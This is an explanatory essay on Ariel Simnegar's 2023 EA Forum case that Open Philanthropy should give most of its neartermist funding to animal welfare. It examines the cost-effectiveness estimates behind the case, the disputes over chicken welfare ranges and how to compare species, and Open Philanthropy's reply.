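# Ariel Simnegar's case for prioritizing animal welfare funding

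## The 2023 proposal to Open Philanthropy

Ariel Simnegar is a quantitative researcher at the hedge fund Walleye Capital who "earns to give", which means working in a well-paid job to donate from the income. In November 2023 Simnegar posted *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The post addressed Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give away most of their money.

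"Neartermist" funding is money for people and animals alive now or soon. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy funds both kinds of work, and Simnegar's proposal would not have changed its longtermist funding.

Neartermists usually use GiveWell's top charities as the benchmark for helping people. GiveWell selects charities with strong evidence that they save or improve lives cheaply. One of them, the Against Malaria Foundation, pays for mosquito nets. Health economists measure the benefits of such work in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each roughly a year of healthy human life. A commenter on Simnegar's post gave the usual calculation, in which saving a child's life costs about $5,000 and adds about 50 years, so a DALY costs about $100. For animals, the standard example is the cage-free campaign, in which advocates press companies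 to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

### Karnofsky's comparison

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had already compared the two kinds of giving in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). (The foundation now operates as Coefficient Giving, according to the editor's note on Karnofsky's *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012).) Karnofsky put the cost of preventing the loss of one year of human life at about $100, GiveWell's figure for its top charity. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, as Karnofsky supposed, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one for every $0.01.

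If a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If the human year counts 10 to 100 times as much, they still do 100 to 1,000 times as much good. The two do equal good per dollar only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the right ratio would fall in such a narrow range. He added in a footnote that both estimates were far from precise and that a proper statistical adjustment should shrink the gap by an unknown amount.

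Karnofsky defended what he called worldview diversification, rather than funding only animals. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and Open Philanthropy puts significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. He argued partly from diminishing returns, guessing that giving ten times as much to causes such as farm animal welfare would accomplish only about twice as much. If a given sum does 1 unit of good in each of nine worldviews and 5 units in a tenth, ten such sums do 9 + 5 = 14 units when spread evenly, but 2 × 5 = 10 units when all spent on the best worldview.

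Concentrating funding on the best worldview does more good than spreading it once that worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. At 100 times, concentration does 200 units of good and spreading does 109. Karnofsky acknowledged that when one worldview points to opportunities that are orders of magnitude better, that advantage probably outweighs diminishing returns. Simnegar's case depends on this being true of animal welfare.

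### What Simnegar asked for

The proposal was that Open Philanthropy scale up its animal welfare grants over several years until they approach a majority of its neartermist grantmaking. Global health and other human causes would keep the rest. If the foundation disagreed, Simnegar asked it to answer three questions in public:

1. How much weight does its theory of welfare give to pleasure and pain, as opposed to other goods such as friendship or knowledge?
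2. How much more does it value a unit of human welfare than an equal unit of animal welfare, purely because the first belongs to a human, and how does it arrive at that figure?
3. How would its views have to change for it to prioritise animal welfare within neartermism?

Simnegar could think of only two philosophical positions that would justify the existing split: that pleasure and pain make up almost none of human welfare, or that human welfare counts vastly more than the same amount of animal welfare. Simnegar did not know whether the foundation held either, and there was little public evidence. Karnofsky had written in 2017 that his reflections pointed against the idea that chickens merit moral concern, and in 2018 that no existing evidence could justify high confidence that animals lack morally relevant consciousness. These remarks are compatible, since a person can doubt a claim without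 being confident that it is false, but they are not enough to determine how a budget should be divided.

The argument for the proposal has two steps. First, the best animal work does far more good per dollar than the best alternative neartermist work, by a factor that Simnegar put at about 1,000. Second, no other consideration is strong enough to justify giving a cause with that large a lead less than half of the money. Someone could accept the factor of 1,000 and still think that a foundation has good reasons to spread its grants. Simnegar replied that those reasons might soften the conclusion without overturning it.

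### How the money was divided

Simnegar analysed Open Philanthropy's published grants and found that animal welfare received an average of 17% of neartermist funding each year. If total neartermist funding stayed constant, giving animal welfare a majority would mean roughly tripling its budget.

Simnegar cited a 2019 survey as evidence that a majority of neartermist funding for animals was not an eccentric target. The survey asked people invited to the EA Leaders Forum, an annual meeting of staff from EA organisations, what share of the movement's resources each cause should receive over the next five years. The mean answer was 12.8% for animals and 10.7% for global health, which put animals at about 54% of the neartermist total.

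The support is weaker than that figure suggests. Only 33 people answered, and the organisers warned against treating the results as a consensus. The 12.8% combines 9.3% for farm animals with 3.5% for wild animals. Farm animals alone came below global health, and Simnegar's cost-effectiveness case rests on cage-free campaigns, which are farm animal work. In the wider movement, respondents to the much larger *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* put global poverty first and left animal welfare out of their top five. *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core* partly defends the leaders' survey, since its priorities matched those of the more engaged half of the community fairly well. Together, the surveys show that experienced people in the movement favoured a split far closer to even than 17 to 83, but they show little support for giving animals a large majority.

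Simnegar's other piece of evidence was a $315,500 grant for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to study which animals matter morally and how much. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in March 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research* (2021), and wrote that the results might help it "prioritize across causes" and revise the assumptions behind worldview diversification. Simnegar argued that one would expect a funder that had paid for research with that purpose to change its allocation when the results strongly favoured animals. Simnegar saw no sign of such a change in Open Philanthropy's plans for 2023.

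The grant shows that Open Philanthropy considered the question relevant to its budget, but Rethink Priorities stated in the comments under Simnegar's post that the project was its own idea. It also said that it had spent about $603,000 more on public moral weight work between 2021 and 2023, using individual donations and unrestricted funds, which means Open Philanthropy paid for roughly a third.

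### Reasons to stop short of a majority

The main difficulty with the second step is diminishing returns. Few organisations do effective work for farm animals and most of them are small, so a sudden large increase in funding could run out of good uses. Simnegar agreed that moving a majority of the funding at once would sharply lower the value of the next dollar, and therefore proposed a gradual increase. Advocates had also put forward ideas for very large animal projects. Simnegar argued that these would still comfortably beat the best human-focused work even if they were ten times less cost-effective than the chicken campaigns. As evidence that good projects were already going unfunded, Simnegar quoted Amanda Hungerford, a program officer on Open Philanthropy's farm animal team, who described having to turn down projects that would probably do a lot of good. Hungerford's remark is decent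 evidence that the team could use some millions more, but not much evidence that it could use a tripled budget.

Bob Fischer, the Rethink Priorities philosopher whose animal welfare estimates the post relies on, raised this doubt in the comments. He agreed that Open Philanthropy should probably spend more on animals but would not endorse spending a majority on them. Some human-focused giving hardly loses value as it grows. GiveDirectly, for example, can keep giving cash to poor households. But Fischer wrote that returns to various sorts of animal spending "may drop precipitously". He allowed that Simnegar might be right that animal spending is better even after the drop, but he had not investigated this and had no idea whether there were good ways to spend another $100 million on animals at that time.

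Karnofsky's rule of thumb is that ten times the money does twice the good. If returns fall smoothly, tripling a budget then raises the good it does by only about 39%, so each added dollar does, on average, about a fifth as much good as each original dollar. A thousandfold advantage would still be large after this fivefold loss, but a tenfold advantage would shrink to twofold, which is well within the error of any estimate in this area. Karnofsky's rule was an intuition, and returns may fall faster than it implies, as Fischer worries.

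Zoë Sigle's *The $120 Million Question* (2026) partly answers Fischer. Sigle asked the four largest funds in effective animal advocacy, including Coefficient Giving's, how much more they could use. They proposed $185.4 million. After removing overlaps and weaker or unsuitable plans, and allowing for a shortage of grantmakers, Sigle estimated that they could absorb about $120 million in the coming year, on top of the roughly $300 million a year that donors already give to farmed animal work. Sigle helps to manage one of the four funds and wrote the post for Senterra Funders, a donor network that raises money for this field. The estimate therefore comes from an interested party, and outsiders cannot check it because the full analysis is confidential. It is still more information than anyone had in 2023.

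Sigle counts extra spending as a good use of money if it does at least roughly a tenth as much good per dollar as cage-free campaigns. This standard matters as much as the total. A project that just meets it would do 100 times as much good per dollar as a malaria charity if the campaigns do 1,000 times as much, but only the same amount if they do ten times as much. The strength of the objection from diminishing returns therefore depends mostly on how the campaigns compare with malaria charities.

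Open Philanthropy was also already the world's largest funder of farm animal welfare, but Simnegar argued that a funder should move money between causes when the evidence changes, however large its existing share. That seems right, because a dominant position is only a reason to expect diminishing returns. It can even count in favour of more spending, because it shows how few others are funding the work. Carl Shulman, a researcher who rejected the estimates behind the factor of 1,000, still commented that he favoured animal work over the foundation's other neartermist grants at the margin, because the field was so neglected.

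Karnofsky had offered a more practical reason for restraint. In its January 2018 update on dividing its capital, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to influence the giving of many other philanthropists, and predicted that its chances would "fall greatly" if it went all-in on animal causes. Simnegar accepted the prediction, trusting Karnofsky's judgment, but pointed out that giving animal welfare a majority of neartermist grants would be far from going all-in. Simnegar added that the foundation's large spending on AI risk, another unusual cause, did not seem to have taken away its capacity to give.

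The 2018 update strengthens Simnegar's distinction. It expected longtermist work to receive at least half of all available capital, so a bare majority of the neartermist remainder would be about a quarter of the foundation's giving, leaving about as much for human causes. Simnegar had not proposed going all-in, the approach the warning was about. Some donors might still be put off by seeing chickens ahead of children, but neither side produced evidence about how many.

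Worldview diversification is a deeper problem for Simnegar's case, because only part of Karnofsky's defence of it relies on comparing amounts of good. He also asked readers to imagine people with incompatible values who make an agreement before knowing which of them will be rich. They would probably agree that whoever gets the money should put some of it into each person's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. In this analogy, the human-centred worldview is represented by a person who gives animals no weight. A 1,000 to 1 result from a calculation that counts animals gives that person no reason to give up their share. A funder who reasons this way can accept Simnegar's arithmetic and still leave the budget unchanged.

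But the same reasoning does not support 17% in particular, and it is about as compatible with giving animals a majority of the funding. Karnofsky admitted in December 2016 that the foundation had no detailed framework for setting the shares, and in January 2018 Open Philanthropy called it a very open question whether and how much the farm animal allocation would grow. Fischer commented that because worldview diversification has no clear procedure for setting an allocation, it is hard to know what people committed to it should do by their own standards.

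A commenter named Marcus, who had talked with Simnegar while the post was being written and agreed with its arguments, pointed out that Open Philanthropy's funds belong to Moskovitz and Tuna, not the EA movement, and that the couple are within their rights if they prefer not to give to animals. Another commenter objected that many people had given up lucrative careers to work directly on the movement's causes, and had earned a say in where its money goes. A third doubted Marcus's premise, having understood that the couple mostly defer to the foundation's researchers. Marcus conceded this but noted that the couple had also chosen the foundation's leaders.

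The documents support Marcus's position on who decides how to divide the money between causes. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2018 that the funders of Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, would make the final decision on how to split capital between worldviews. Simnegar could accept all this, having asked the foundation for its reasons without claiming any right to its funds. The couple's ownership doesn't affect whether animal welfare is the better use of the money, but it limits what winning the argument could achieve, since they could hear it out and still decline if their values differ. Marcus advised sympathetic readers to start with their own donations. One of them, posting as MathiasKB, had already put a significant part of a personal financial cushion into starting a new animal welfare organisation.

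## How the thousandfold estimate is built and challenged

Simnegar's post gives the factor of 1,000 without showing the calculation. A footnote cites Vasco Grilo's *Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?* (2023). When a commenter asked why the calculation was missing, Simnegar replied that a precise figure might understate the uncertainty. Simnegar believed that, given Rethink Priorities' figures for chickens, most plausible choices of the other inputs produce a multiple on the order of 1,000.

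### What the chicken figure means

Rethink Priorities compares species by their welfare ranges, the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience. If a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5, the hen's range is 10% of the human's. The "best" human state here is the average welfare of an average person in full health, so a year at 50 is worth one DALY. In Rethink Priorities' illustration, a caged hen lives at −2.5 and a cage-free hen at −1.25. Moving a hen out of a cage therefore improves her welfare by 1.25 units, which is worth 1.25 / 50 = 0.025 DALYs per year.

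This conversion assumes hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, regardless of species. The example also assumes that the worst states are as bad as the best are good.

Nobody can directly measure how intense a chicken's pain is compared with a human's, so Fischer's team at Rethink Priorities started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals to learn or to choose between options. They listed about 100 traits that might go with more intense feelings, such as reversal learning, the ability to drop a rewarded behaviour once it is no longer rewarded. They then searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in 11 farmed species. The team put the results through several models and ran simulations to get a distribution of possible welfare ranges. They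 then adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than humans do, and for the chance that a species feels nothing. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical document, gives chickens a mean probability of sentience of 0.876.

The median estimate of a chicken's welfare range is 0.332 of a human's, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869. The estimate compares the intensity of experiences at a moment and does not account for how long each animal lives, so it does not mean that one person is worth three chickens.

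Rethink Priorities calls its estimates "placeholders". In a comment on Simnegar's post, Fischer wrote that he regretted leading with them. He said the project's actual conclusion was that the farmed vertebrates are probably within a factor of ten of humans. Rethink Priorities gives this a 65% chance of being true, assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient. The project's later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, describes its results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". Rethink Priorities' web page still gives 0.332 for chickens.

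In *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024), Nick Laing, who works in global health, showed that an animal's median welfare range is close to the share of behavioural traits it has multiplied by its probability of sentience. For chickens, this implies a share of a little under 40%. Rethink Priorities recorded each trait as present or absent, though it acknowledges that many come in degrees. This method can hardly produce a very small number for an animal that learns, chooses and cares for its young. The chicken estimate of 0.332 may still be right, but it is weak evidence against someone who thinks a hen's feelings are hundreds of times fainter than a human's.

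### From a welfare range to a multiple

Hamish McDoodles, the commenter who had asked for the calculation, supplied one in the comments under *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*. It starts with an estimate by the researcher Saulius Šimčikas that past corporate campaigns improved 41 years of chicken life per dollar. McDoodles multiplied this by the welfare range and by 0.5, a number that he said he had made up for how much of a hen's welfare a cage takes away:

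41 × 0.332 × 0.5 ≈ 6.8 human-equivalent years per dollar

GiveWell's charities buy about 0.01 DALYs per dollar, so the campaigns come out about 680 times better.

Another commenter objected that this treats saving a year of human life as equal to lifting someone from the bottom of their welfare range to the top, although an hour of ordinary life is worth far less than the difference between an hour of the worst torture and an hour of the greatest happiness. The objection is correct, but fixing the error doesn't help human charities, because Rethink Priorities defines a healthy year as worth half of the human range. If a hen gains half of her whole range by leaving the cage, the multiple doubles to about 1,360. It stays at 680 if she gains half of only the negative part, and falls to 340 if she gains a quarter of the negative part, as in Rethink Priorities' illustration.

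The invented 0.5 is a bigger problem. Emre, a commenter who does animal welfare work with EA funding, raised it in a Forum *Discussion thread* (2024). He said "the core question" is how much leaving a cage is worth to a chicken in terms of human welfare, and he did not think welfare ranges answer it.

Grilo estimated how much welfare reforms help chickens using data from the Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how many hours chickens spend in annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating pain. Grilo assumed that hurtful pain is 10 times as bad as annoying pain, disabling pain 100 times as bad as hurtful pain, and excruciating pain 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain. Grilo also assumed that an ordinary waking hour for a human is as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad. On these assumptions, the average moment in a conventionally farmed chicken's life is 2.57 times as bad as the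 average human moment is good, and welfare reforms reduce this to 0.47 times. A year of reform for one chicken is therefore worth 2.57 − 0.47 = 2.1 human years.

Grilo used Šimčikas's estimate that the campaigns improve 15 chicken-years per dollar, which gives 31.5 human-years per dollar. Saving a life for $3,500 in a region where life expectancy is 61.7 years gives 0.0176 human-years per dollar. The ratio is about 1,790, slightly above the 1,710 that Simnegar quoted in the comments.

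Grilo's calculation is about broilers, chickens farmed for meat, but Simnegar uses it to support a claim about cage-free campaigns for egg-laying hens. Broiler reforms and cage-free reforms prevent different kinds of pain, so the result for one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

### Lower multiples from the same sources

During a Forum debate in October 2024, a writer called titotal noticed that published multiples ranged from 35 to about 1,500, although all relied on Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges and Šimčikas's data. *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* (2024), by titotal, reconstructs the calculations.

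On titotal's reading of Šimčikas, each dollar spent up to 2018 moved about 42 hens out of cages. Following Rethink Priorities' approach, titotal cut this by 40%, to 25.2, to allow for weaker opportunities in future. The main benefit to a hen is about 307 fewer hours of distress at having no nest, which the Welfare Footprint Project classes as disabling pain. Laura Duffy, then at Rethink Priorities, had valued a year of disabling pain at 2 to 10 DALYs. With the other kinds of pain included, each hen gains about 0.24 DALYs before adjusting for species. Multiplying by 0.332 for that adjustment gives 25.2 × 0.24 × 0.332 ≈ 2 DALYs per dollar. This is about 100 times the 0.02 DALYs per dollar that titotal used for the Against Malaria Foundation, and it would be about 200 times McDoodles's figure of 0.01 for GiveWell's charities.

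Rethink Priorities' own models gave even lower multiples. Duffy's report implied about 60, which titotal attributed to an inconsistency. Caged hens had longer laying lives in the model, but their hours of pain were not increased to match, which reduced the benefit of the reform by around 40%. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities replied that this was the more conservative choice, but could not say whether it was deliberate. The organisation's online calculator gave 35. titotal could not explain this figure but suspected that the default inputs were wrong.

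The best supported of the three lower figures is therefore 100, though it may be too high for new donations. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy put the value of further campaigns at a fifth of Šimčikas's average, while titotal had used three fifths. Using a fifth would lower the estimate from 100 to about 33.

When titotal raised the discrepancy, Simnegar said that the calculator had come out about two weeks before the original post, after some seven months of work on it, and that checking the multiple against the calculator would have been a good idea. Simnegar was "very open to updating" the figure, but said that every version still put animal welfare orders of magnitude ahead. A multiple of 35, however, is only about one and a half orders of magnitude.

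Simnegar tentatively blamed the gap on Grilo's heavy weights for severe pain. titotal agreed, and added that Grilo had not discounted for weaker future campaigns. Using Rethink Priorities' approach, titotal estimated that broiler campaigns are only about 12 times as valuable as malaria nets. Grilo's multiple for broilers is nearly 150 times as high as titotal's.

Grilo defended the weights in the comments under titotal's post. On Duffy's figures, about 15 minutes of excruciating pain cancels out a day of healthy life. Grilo thought that much pain would make the day clearly bad, because the category covers pain such as severe burning, which people will not normally tolerate even for a few seconds. On Grilo's own figures, less than one second is enough to cancel the day. Fifteen minutes may well be too long, but that alone does not support a figure as low as one second. Michael St. Jules, a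 former Rethink Priorities researcher who had commented on Simnegar's draft, also thought the organisation's weights were too low, and was sympathetic to valuing a year of disabling pain at around 50 DALYs. Simnegar's intuitions were closer to Grilo's weights than to Rethink Priorities', and Simnegar wanted a survey of how ordinary people trade off different levels of pain.

Until there is better evidence on those trade-offs, the thousandfold estimate applies to people who share Grilo's view of extreme pain. Someone who accepts all of Rethink Priorities' assumptions, including its pain weights, should expect a figure closer to 100.

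### Rejecting hedonism or unitarianism

Simnegar argued that rejecting hedonism isn't enough to avoid the conclusion. With a multiple of 1,000, animal welfare still has a 10 to 1 advantage if pleasure and pain are only 1% of what matters. Fischer had argued that a different theory of welfare would probably change the comparison between species by less than a factor of ten, and Rethink Priorities estimates the likely reduction for animals at about two thirds.

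Simnegar cited several medical studies to show that pain is a large part of human welfare. In one, extreme pain or discomfort lowered health-related quality of life by 41%. In another, the loss from nerve damage ranged from 39% when diabetes was the cause to 85% after failed back surgery. In a third, patients with chronic muscle and joint pain preferred a gamble with a 20% chance of death and an 80% chance of a cure to living with their condition.

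These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pleasure and pain make up only 1% of welfare. Severe pain also stops people from working and seeing friends, so part of the measured loss is a loss of other goods. But for the 1% figure to be right, almost all of the loss would have to be of that kind, which seems unlikely. Still, the studies do not show that pain outweighs everything else. A commenter under titotal's post pointed out that even people with these conditions usually want to go on living.

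Simnegar also used a thought experiment about a world where hundreds of people are drowning in lava and one person enjoys extraordinary love, knowledge and friendship. Someone who thinks such goods make the human welfare range 1,000 times as wide as pleasure and pain alone would have to call this world good on balance. Few people would accept that, and it would hardly be easier to accept with 35 people in the lava, so this part of Simnegar's case holds up even if the multiple is much lower than 1,000.

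The other way to avoid the conclusion is hierarchicalism, the view that a unit of human welfare counts for more than an equal unit of animal welfare. Simnegar tested the traits people offer to justify this by looking for humans who lack them. Infants are not much more intelligent than adult chickens, and some people with severe mental disabilities may never be more intelligent than pigs, but we should care deeply about both groups of people. In response to the idea that species membership is what counts, Simnegar asked whether we would care 1,000 times less about Danes if we learned that they descended from a different hominid.

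The examples are persuasive against anyone who values humans 1,000 times more than animals because of a single trait. They are less persuasive against a smaller preference, such as tenfold, or one based on our relationships with other humans rather than traits. A commenter suspected that people's choices imply they value humans 1,000 to 10,000 times more. The reply was that relying on people's choices would also mean heavily discounting the welfare of foreigners.

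Simnegar aimed to show that no single moderate disagreement can close a thousandfold gap. The table shows the multiple after dividing it by 100 for rejecting one of the two assumptions, and by another 100 for rejecting the other.

| Starting multiple | After one division by 100 | After two divisions by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Simnegar) | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 (titotal) | 1 | 0.01 |
| 60 (Duffy's report) | 0.6 | 0.006 |
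| 35 (Rethink Priorities' calculator) | 0.35 | 0.0035 |

Any value below 1 means that GiveWell's charities do more good per dollar. A multiple of 1,000 stays above 1 after one discount but falls below it after both, and Simnegar acknowledged that the two could combine. With the lower multiples, one discount is enough to produce a tie or reverse the ranking. Simnegar also allowed that the next dollar given to the campaigns might do only a tenth as much good as the average dollar so far. That alone would reduce 1,000 to 100, and a single hundredfold discount would then produce a tie.

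But a discount of 100 is severe. Cutting the chicken figure by two thirds to account for rejecting hedonism, and then counting human welfare ten times as heavily, gives a total discount of 30. The four multiples become 33, 3.3, 2 and 1.2. Animal welfare still leads in all four cases, although leads of 1.2 or 2 are too small to mean much with inputs this uncertain.

Simnegar offered a version of the argument for readers who distrust formal philosophy. In it, Simnegar argues that a chicken probably suffers about a third as much as a human would from similar treatment, and that preventing extreme suffering sometimes matters more than love or friendship. For $5,000, a donor can either spare 50,000 hens from a year of serious suffering or give one person a lifetime of love and friendship. This version is easier to follow, but it isn't independent of the formal one because the one-third figure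 is also Rethink Priorities' median.

### Neuron counts

McDoodles preferred to compare species by the number of neurons in the cortex or its equivalent, which makes a year of a chicken's life worth about 0.003 of a human year. More neurons mean more computing power, which he thought plausibly means more consciousness. The measure is also simple, and a ratio of 300 chicken-years to one human year sounded about right to him.

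Putting 0.003 into his calculation gives 41 × 0.003 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06 DALYs per dollar, about six times as good as GiveWell's charities. McDoodles first ranked human charities ahead because of an arithmetic error. When a reader corrected it, he agreed that animal charities were still about ten times as cost-effective. In titotal's more detailed model, cage-free campaigns tie with human charities, and broiler campaigns are about a tenth as cost-effective.

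St. Jules once defended neuron counts but changed his mind. Animals with more neurons tend to have more abilities, but he thought most of those abilities were irrelevant to how bad intense pain feels. He asked what humans have that would make excruciating pain hundreds of times worse for them than for a chicken, if a chicken can already feel such pain. A commenter suggested self-awareness. St. Jules answered that intense pain takes over attention, which may leave little room for self-awareness when the pain is at its worst. His argument is a good reason not to rely on neuron counts alone, but animals with larger brains might still feel more, and Shulman argued that even a small chance of this could change the answer.

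### The two envelopes problem

Shulman's objection is about how to average over competing theories. Suppose you think a chicken's welfare range is equally likely to be half or a thousandth of a human's. If you fix the human's value at 1, the chicken's average value is (0.5 + 0.001) / 2 ≈ 0.25, so a human is worth about four chickens. If you fix the chicken's value at 1, the human's average value is (2 + 1,000) / 2 = 501, so a human is worth about 500 chickens. The beliefs are the same in both cases, but in McDoodles's calculation the first average makes the campaigns about 510 times as good as GiveWell's charities, and the second makes them only about four times as good. Philosophers call this the two envelopes problem, after a puzzle about swapping envelopes of money.

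Rethink Priorities held the human value fixed and averaged the animal's value across theories. Shulman argued that this largely decided the result in advance, because any theory on which large brains matter vastly more gives the small animal a value near zero and hardly moves the average. He compared an elephant with a fruit fly. Rewards and punishments change millions of times as many computations in the elephant's brain as in the fly's, and if there is even a 1% chance that moral importance grows in proportion to that number, the elephant's expected value is enormous compared with the fly's. Shulman agreed that the effect is smaller for chickens than for shrimp or flies.

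Fischer replied that some theories imply the opposite, since more intelligent animals might need less intense pain to learn from their mistakes. He wanted a method whose results wouldn't depend entirely on whichever unlikely theory implies the biggest difference between humans and animals. But he called Shulman's concerns significant and said that the team would think more about them. Shulman answered that he wasn't thinking of theories with only a tiny chance of being true.

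Adding theories that favour small animals doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three theories are equally likely: a human is worth 1,000 chickens, the two are worth the same, or a chicken is worth 1,000 humans. If we fix the value of a human, a chicken is worth about 334 humans on average, but if we fix the value of a chicken, a human is worth about 334 chickens.

Grilo's solution was a geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios instead of adding them and gives the same answer whichever species' value is fixed. Grilo gave a weight of 1/12 to a neuron-based human-to-chicken ratio of 389 and 11/12 to a ratio of about 3, which matches Rethink Priorities' median. With these weights, an ordinary average puts a chicken at 0.305 of a human if the human value is fixed and 0.028 if the chicken value is fixed. The geometric mean gives 0.223 in both cases.

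Shulman objected that this method can give absurd results. If we compared the mass of one person with the mass of humanity on 12 measures, most of them per head, a geometric mean would put the two within a factor of ten. Grilo replied that we know which measure of mass is correct, whereas nobody knows which measure of welfare is. This answers the analogy but doesn't show that the geometric mean is right. The geometric mean removes the inconsistency by giving extreme theories very little influence, and Shulman and Grilo disagree about how much influence those theories deserve.

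St. Jules defended fixing the human value. He argued that we know our own experiences directly and value them, so human experience is the natural unit and the uncertainty is about how closely other animals resemble us. He also thought it very unlikely that an experience's importance depends on how much reward and punishment change the brain, because those changes happen unconsciously and someone could block them without changing how the experience feels.

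This is the best of the replies because it gives a reason to choose one unit over another. It works well for uncertainty about facts, such as whether a hen's pain resembles ours, but less well for disagreement about whether a larger mind's pain matters more. St. Jules conceded that theories favouring large brains could dominate if they deserve more than a tiny probability. With Grilo's illustrative weights, fixing the chicken's value instead of the human's would divide the multiple by about 11, reducing 1,000 to about 90 and 100 to about 9.

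## Open Philanthropy's reply and the 2024 debate

Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's Global Health and Wellbeing grantmaking, which covers both people and farm animals, replied for the foundation in the comments under *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*. Simnegar had sent the foundation a draft beforehand. Oehlsen agreed that it had said little about its thinking. She said human work and animal work each had a separate "bar", a rough minimum of good per dollar that a grant must reach, and that staff had not concentrated on comparing the two areas. She was unsure whether they should try to make the next dollar do equal good in both or keep dividing the money by worldview.

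The foundation's estimates nevertheless differed sharply from Simnegar's. Oehlsen put the gap between the next animal grant and the next human grant "within one order of magnitude, not three", and called a gap of that size well within the margin of error. Her multiple is therefore at most 10, at least a hundred times smaller than Simnegar's 1,000.

### Where the hundredfold difference comes from

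Oehlsen attributed the difference to a combination of three inputs: how many animals or people a further grant reaches, how bad suffering is compared with how good pleasant experiences are, and how much an animal's welfare counts compared with a human's (moral weights). She gave a number only for the first. The foundation thought new grants were about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in Šimčikas's analysis, because it had already covered many of the best opportunities.

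That lowers the estimate from 1,000 to 200. The other inputs must lower it by a further factor of at least 20 to reach 10, or by 2,000 if the foundation thinks human work is ten times better. Simnegar's tenfold discount for new campaigns was larger than Oehlsen's, so the dispute is really about how much a reform benefits a chicken and how much moral weight a chicken has.

Oehlsen calculated that, if the thousandfold claim is true, moving a chicken from unreformed to reformed conditions for 0.85 years does as much good as a year of human life. Grilo's inputs give the same number. On those inputs, GiveWell's charities buy 0.0176 human years per dollar. Multiplying that by 1,000 and dividing by 15 chicken-years per dollar gives about 1.17 human years per chicken-year, or 0.85 chicken-years per human year. That exchange rate, which many people would find hard to accept, depends on Grilo's low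 figure for how many chickens a dollar reaches. With McDoodles's inputs of 41 chicken-years and 0.01 DALYs per dollar, the same multiple requires about four chicken-years per human year. Multiplying Oehlsen's 0.85 by 20 suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted at least 17 chicken-years per human year.

Her remark that Grilo's analysis implied "a much wider welfare range" than the foundation's caused some confusion. Grilo had used a single figure for chickens, 0.332, and wondered whether she meant that the foundation was more certain about it than Rethink Priorities. Her description of the input suggests she was instead referring to whether bad experiences are worse than good ones are good. Grilo's weights make an hour of excruciating human pain 100,000 times as bad as an ordinary waking hour is good. A foundation with a narrower range would give far less weight to the worst moments of a chicken's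 life.

Oehlsen said that the foundation did not use Rethink Priorities' moral weights. Its own were lower and drew partly on earlier work by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. Grilo pointed out that Muehlhauser had guessed in 2018, with 80% confidence, that a year of a chicken's life was worth between 0.00005 and 10 human years. Multiplying those limits by Karnofsky's 10,000 makes the campaigns between half as good and 100,000 times as good as GiveWell's charities. Shulman noted in another exchange that Muehlhauser had warned against treating such numbers as expected moral weights, but a range that wide still supports Grilo's complaint that the question deserved a major investigation.

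A commenter named Will asked why the foundation had paid for Rethink Priorities' research and then ignored it. Shulman replied that research can be worth buying even if it shifts a budget only modestly, and that spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on a study does not commit a funder to moving billions. Will accepted this but did not understand why the foundation had apparently not shifted its budget at all, and eventually concluded that the foundation must consider the research flawed. His evidence was Shulman's own criticism, but Shulman had said he could not speak for Open Philanthropy.

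### What the reply left open

Simnegar asked whether the foundation would change its allocation if its estimates came to differ by several orders of magnitude, and whether it would publish its moral weights. Oehlsen expected the foundation to adjust its allocation if it became confident both that it should equalise returns and that the differences were large, though program staff would get plenty of notice. She was wary of sharing numbers that people might take too seriously, and could not commit to a date or say what the foundation would release. Her reply partly answered Simnegar's question about what would change the foundation's mind, but did not answer the questions about how much pleasure and pain matter or how much more a human counts than an animal.

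Oehlsen also never said whether animal welfare or global health was ahead. James Özden, who writes about animal advocacy, assumed that it was animal welfare, and asked why the foundation would then spend six times as much on people. He thought the ratio should be closer to one to one. Simnegar later found this reading plausible, because Open Philanthropy could have written that global health looked better and didn't. The reading is natural, since Oehlsen was contrasting her estimate with one in which animal welfare is ahead. But the omission is weak evidence for it, because someone who thinks two options are roughly equal has little reason to say which is better.

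Even if another dollar did more good for animals than for people, that would not settle how to divide the money. It would be a reason to shift funding towards animals until the next dollar did equal good in both areas, which could happen well before or well after an even split. Grilo added that Özden's argument assumes Open Philanthropy wants to equalise returns, which it had not decided to do. But Grilo also noted that the foundation had opened six new areas focused on people in the last few years, including South Asian air quality and innovation policy, and suspected that it could have done more for animals if it had wanted to.

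### The debate week

The dispute reached a wider audience with the EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week*, which ran from 7 to 13 October 2024. Logged-in users could use a slider on the front page to show, under their own user names, how much they agreed that an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. The scale ran from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), and the money could be spent over any length of time.

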